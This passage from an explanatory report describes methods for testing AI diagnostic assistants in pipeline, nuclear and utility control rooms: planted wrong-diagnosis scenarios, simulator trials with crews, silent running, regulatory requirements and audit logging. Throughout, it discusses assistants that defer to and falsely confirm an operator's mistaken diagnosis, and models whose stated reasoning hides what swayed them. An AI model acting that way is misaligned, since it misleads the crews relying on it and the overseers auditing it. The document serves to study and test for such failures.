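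A stronger safeguard is to test the model on a second version of the accident with a different cause. This version would keep the planned shutdown, the closed valves at Niles and the repeated alarms, but a simulator would supply readings from an intact line. The holding pressure would be too low to keep the line full, and the vapour gap would account for all the missing oil, so column separation would be the right diagnosis. A model that relies only on memorized details of the report will probably call both versions a leak, while one that uses the readings should tell them apart.

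Companies can also use their own unpublished incidents. These should include mistakes that crews corrected quickly and cases where the first explanation was right, since public accident reports contain few of either.

Replaying a recorded incident is a good test of the assistant's first objection but a poor test of the conversation that follows, because the recording cannot change in response to what the assistant says. If the assistant asks for a check that nobody made in 2010, the tester has no result to give it. If it would have persuaded the crew to leave the pumps off, the readings recorded after the restart don't show what would have happened.

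### Simulator trials with crews

Trials with licensed crews on a full simulator can measure whether an assistant's objection changes what the crew does. They should compare crews with no assistant, crews whose assistant defers to the operator, and crews whose assistant makes its own diagnosis. The first group shows how many crews would find the mistake anyway. Comparing the other two groups with it shows how much harm false confirmation does and how much objections help. The two assistants should look and sound alike.

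Researchers have to lead crews into a wrong diagnosis without making the right one impossible to find. Believing a false reading from an instructor who poses as a trusted colleague is hardly a diagnostic error. A fair scenario uses ordinary events to suggest an innocent explanation, keeps every working instrument consistent with the true fault, and includes enough evidence for a competent crew to identify that fault.

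The NRC describes a suitable case in NUREG-0711 (2012), the guidance its staff use to review control-room designs. When a tube breaks in a steam generator, radioactive water enters the circuit that carries steam to the turbine, where radiation monitors normally detect it. If those monitors have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level, and can wrongly attribute them to other causes even though no one has lied to it.

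Before the trial, engineers who don't know the answer should try to find the fault from the scenario's readings. If they can't, the scenario is unfair. The people who play technicians elsewhere in the plant also need scripted answers, because an improvised hint could decide the result. Four of the crews studied by Roth and colleagues recognised a leak only after an instructor telephoned with a strong clue. The obvious explanation should be right in about half of the scenarios, or crews will learn to reject it automatically.

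Researchers should record each crew's diagnosis before switching the assistant on, and compare only the crews that were wrong at that point. An independent assistant that runs from the start will keep some crews from forming the wrong hypothesis. The crews that still form it may be the hardest to persuade, which would make the assistant's recovery rate look unfairly low.

Evaluators can learn a crew's diagnosis by having a manager phone for a status report. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, point out that the usual measures of operators' situation awareness rely heavily on self-reports or post-trial questionnaires and cannot track changes during an incident. Pausing the simulator to ask would be more timely, but the question might make the crew reconsider. All crews should receive the same calls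 at the same times, so that if the calls also make crews reconsider, they affect every condition alike.

The trial could use 12 crews and three faults of similar difficulty, arranged as follows. The order of the faults would vary within each row.

| Crews | Leak after restart | Faulty flow meter | Stuck valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No assistant | Deferring | Independent |
| 5–8 | Independent | No assistant | Deferring |
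| 9–12 | Deferring | Independent | No assistant |

The NRC recommends planned balancing of this kind because random assignment controls bias only when there are many crews. Crews are scarce, and Roth and colleagues had at most 11 at each plant. Even if all 14 crews in a study recovered with an assistant's help, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%. If only eight of those crews had formed the wrong hypothesis at first, it could be as high as 31%.

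Comparing two conditions takes more crews still. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the true recovery rates and each crew takes part in only one condition, the approximate number of crews needed in each is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 30% of crews recover without an assistant and 10% with a deferring one, a study needs about 59 crews per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an independent assistant raises recovery from 30% to 70%, about 21 per condition are enough. Testing every crew in all three conditions reduces these numbers, but a crew that has already been misled may be more suspicious the next time. Several companies would probably have to pool their crews to measure anything but a large effect.

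### Silent running and logged use

An assistant that passes its simulator tests can then run alongside live operations without showing its answers to the crew. This exposes it to worn instruments, missing data, and the maintenance work that simulators leave out. Engineers later establish what caused each incident and compare that cause with the operator's and the assistant's diagnoses.

A silent trial, in which operators don't see the assistant's output, tests deference only if the assistant is told what the operator thinks. A company could run two copies, one that receives only plant data and one that also receives the operator's diagnosis from the control-room log. If the second copy agrees with operators much more often, including when they are wrong, the log is causing it to make errors.

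The company must also decide beforehand what to do if the silent assistant detects a probable leak. Withholding the warning to protect the experiment would be indefensible, so an engineer outside the control room should receive urgent warnings and have authority to intervene.

Reviewers need to check some of the assistant's agreements as well as its disagreements. Suppose operators make 1,000 diagnoses, 50 of them wrong, with the independent assistant from the start of this section, which also objects to 10% of correct diagnoses. It would agree with the operator 860 times, including five false confirmations. If it instead deferred half the time, it would agree about 930 times, with 27 or 28 false confirmations. A random check of one agreement in ten would have a 94% chance of including at least one false confirmation from the deferring assistant, compared with 41% for the independent one.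 A single year's sample can therefore expose heavy deference, but it cannot prove that the rate of false confirmations is low.

If the results are good, the company can start showing operators the assistant's answers, while logging every exchange and continuing the same review. It can then measure whether crews act on the assistant's objections during real work. It will rarely learn what crews would have done without the assistant, so it needs to run the simulator trials first.

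### Integrated system validation in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry already tests people and equipment together in a process called integrated system validation. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a methodology for the NRC, and NUREG-0711 contains the current criteria. Crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents on a simulator that reproduces the control room, including delays in the arrival of data. Companies must set the pass mark for each measure in advance and correct any failure before the NRC accepts the design.

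Several of the criteria would apply to an assistant with little change. The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design. Participants should be representative operators, so a company should not select its best crews or use people who took part in earlier evaluations. The NRC also warns companies against choosing mainly easy, familiar scenarios or ones in which they expect only good results.

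NUREG-0711 comes close to requiring a planted-hypothesis test. It calls for situations "specifically designed to create human errors" to test whether the crew recovers. But a company could meet this criterion by testing only a slip at the controls, or a misdiagnosis that the crew never mentions to the assistant. The guidance should explicitly require a scenario in which the crew is wrong, the assistant receives the crew's diagnosis, and the evidence against it is available.

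Validation must also account for variation in the assistant's answers. A language model may answer the same question differently for two crews, whereas a button on a conventional panel gives both the same response. Each simulator trial is therefore only one sample of the assistant's behaviour. Testers could save the conversations and regenerate the assistant's replies many times offline, which would show whether a crew happened to receive an unusually good or bad answer.

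Setting the pass mark is harder. The NRC allows companies to base one on an engineering requirement, an existing system, a set of earlier systems or expert judgement, but no earlier assistants have known false-confirmation rates to compare with. The obvious benchmark is a crew without an assistant, and the assistant should at least not make recovery less likely. However, a company that tests only a dozen crews could easily miss real harm, so it should also set a separate limit on false confirmations in the offline tests, based on the consequences of a missed error.

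NUREG-0711 allows exceptions to validation for changes that have little overall effect on workload and the likelihood of error. A company might argue that a chat window qualifies because it controls nothing, but the assistant may change how a crew reaches a diagnosis, which is a central part of the crew's work.

### What regulators require now

The NRC began a review of its rules for AI in June 2023. It examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the framework was "generally sufficient", although some areas might need clearer guidance. An NRC presentation lists eight categories of possible gaps, including initial testing programmes that may leave out AI, periodic testing and monitoring, and training and human factors engineering. According to Nuclear Engineering International, AI may change operators' roles, and it is unclear how training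 programmes should reflect this. A test with a mistaken operator would fit into these areas, but the NRC's identification of a gap does not make such a test a requirement.

International work is also at an early stage. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that regulators and other experts have worked through a trial case on AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time.

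Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It names automation bias but has no equivalent warning about a system that follows the person. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) observes that the article leaves the practical design to providers and to the organisations that use the systems. Article 14 does not require a test with a mistaken operator.

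The article also does not apply to control rooms yet. National Law Review reports that legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, generally exempts systems already in use by the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

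It is also unclear which assistants the rules will cover. The Act's infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating, electricity and some other services, so an assistant on an oil pipeline may fall outside it. Under the 2026 amendments, software used only for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety is. If a vendor described a diagnostic chatbot as user assistance, a regulator would have to decide whether agreeing with an operator's wrong diagnosis counts as a failure when the chatbot is otherwise working as designed.

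In their guidance on AI in industrial plants, the US agency CISA and its partner agencies recommend that crews check AI output against other sensors. A company could follow that advice fully and still not know how its assistant responds to a crew's mistake. NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American power grid, but its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is only advisory.

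Federal pipeline rules require companies to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise. Companies must also train controllers alongside the colleagues they would work with in an emergency, much as the NTSB recommended after Marshall. These exercises could easily include an assistant that endorses a wrong diagnosis, but the rules don't require it.

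Some regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes an order of 17 September 2026 in which New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. The companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The lists would at least show which control rooms have an assistant to test.

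### Records for reconstructing an exchange

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. If it is right, most utilities could not establish after an accident whether a mistaken diagnosis had started with the assistant or the operator.

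Saving the chat is not enough. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models that can give different answers to the same input. A useful record would contain:

- the plant readings the assistant received, with their times
- the operator's exact words and the assistant's exact reply
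- the assistant's diagnosis before it received the operator's hypothesis
- the instructions and documents in the prompt, and the versions of the model and software
- what the crew did next, and the cause that engineers eventually established

Even a complete record may not explain why the assistant agreed. Lehle and Kaesmayr distinguish a traceable process from truthful reasoning, citing 2023 research by Turpin and others that found models' written reasoning could misrepresent what had influenced their answers. An assistant may write that it diagnosed a slack line because of the recent restart, when it actually changed its answer because of the operator's message.

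Investigators can test whether the operator's hypothesis influenced the assistant's answer by rerunning the saved input with and without the hypothesis. If the assistant names a leak in 45 of 50 runs without the hypothesis and in 12 of 50 with it, the hypothesis clearly influenced the answer, whatever reason the assistant gave. The test requires the same version of the model, so a company that rents its model should agree with the vendor on how long old versions will remain available.

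Regulators and auditors increasingly expect such records. Ofgem (2026), Britain's energy regulator, treats auditability as an operational requirement in its work on AI for energy asset data. An article in Utility Dive recommends that US utilities ask vendors of cybersecurity compliance AI whether they can produce an audit trail for any decision from the past three years. The same logging would support the tests described here, although neither source concerns control-room diagnosis.

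### Testing again after an update

A validation result applies only to the whole system tested, including the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the plant data it receives. A new model may diagnose faults better but still defer more to the operator. Even a small change to the prompt can affect the result, as it did in Kim's chemical-plant test.

Companies should therefore rerun the offline tests after every such change, before operators see the new version. Comparing totals is a weak way to detect deterioration. If the old version confirmed none of 300 wrong hypotheses and the new one confirms three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Because both versions were tested on the same cases, engineers can examine those three and run each one repeatedly on both. They should also keep some cases hidden from developers, because adjusting the assistant until it passes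 a known set reveals little about its other faults.

Simulator trials are too expensive to repeat for every update, but they are necessary when the assistant starts to object in a different way, gains access to new instruments or takes on a different role, because earlier trials didn't test how crews respond to that version. When validation reveals a design fault, the NRC generally expects companies to check the correction with the same method that found it. An assistant that failed because crews ignored its objections would therefore have to succeed in a new trial with crews, even if its offline scores had improved.

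Vendors can make validation impossible by changing a hosted model without notice. A control room needs a fixed version and the right to refuse updates until it has tested them. Running the assistant without an urgent security patch can be risky, so the company should be able to switch it off while testing the patch.

### Do staged errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to planted-hypothesis tests is that they don't fully reproduce the way a real operator is mistaken. In an offline test, the "operator" is a line of text containing only the reasons the tester wrote, whereas a real operator can answer the assistant's objection with new arguments, some of them true. Simulator crews can do this too, but they know that something is about to go wrong and someone is watching. NUREG-0711 warns that participants may try to excel for an observer, or guess what the testers want to find. A crew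 that guesses the study is about bad AI advice will probably trust the assistant less than it would at work.

Simulators also rarely reproduce the pressure to keep a plant running. The NRC cites the absence of conflict between productivity and safety as one limitation that companies should document. At Marshall, closing the line would have delayed deliveries and meant a difficult conversation with customers if there was no leak.

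Testers can reduce some of these differences by letting crews form the wrong hypothesis themselves, taking scenarios from the company's own near misses, and scheduling the trials within regular retraining, where unusual faults are common. They can also count unnecessary shutdowns against the crew's score. After deployment, the company can compare the assistant's behaviour during real operator errors with its test results, although collecting enough errors may take years.

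Because staged tests still differ from real operation, they are better at ruling out a bad assistant than at certifying a good one. If an assistant abandons a correct diagnosis because a scripted operator insists three times, there is little reason to expect it to resist a real operator with better arguments. If it passes, a real operator may still persuade it. Similarly, if alert crews on a simulator ignore its objections, tired crews at 4 a.m. are unlikely to pay more attention.
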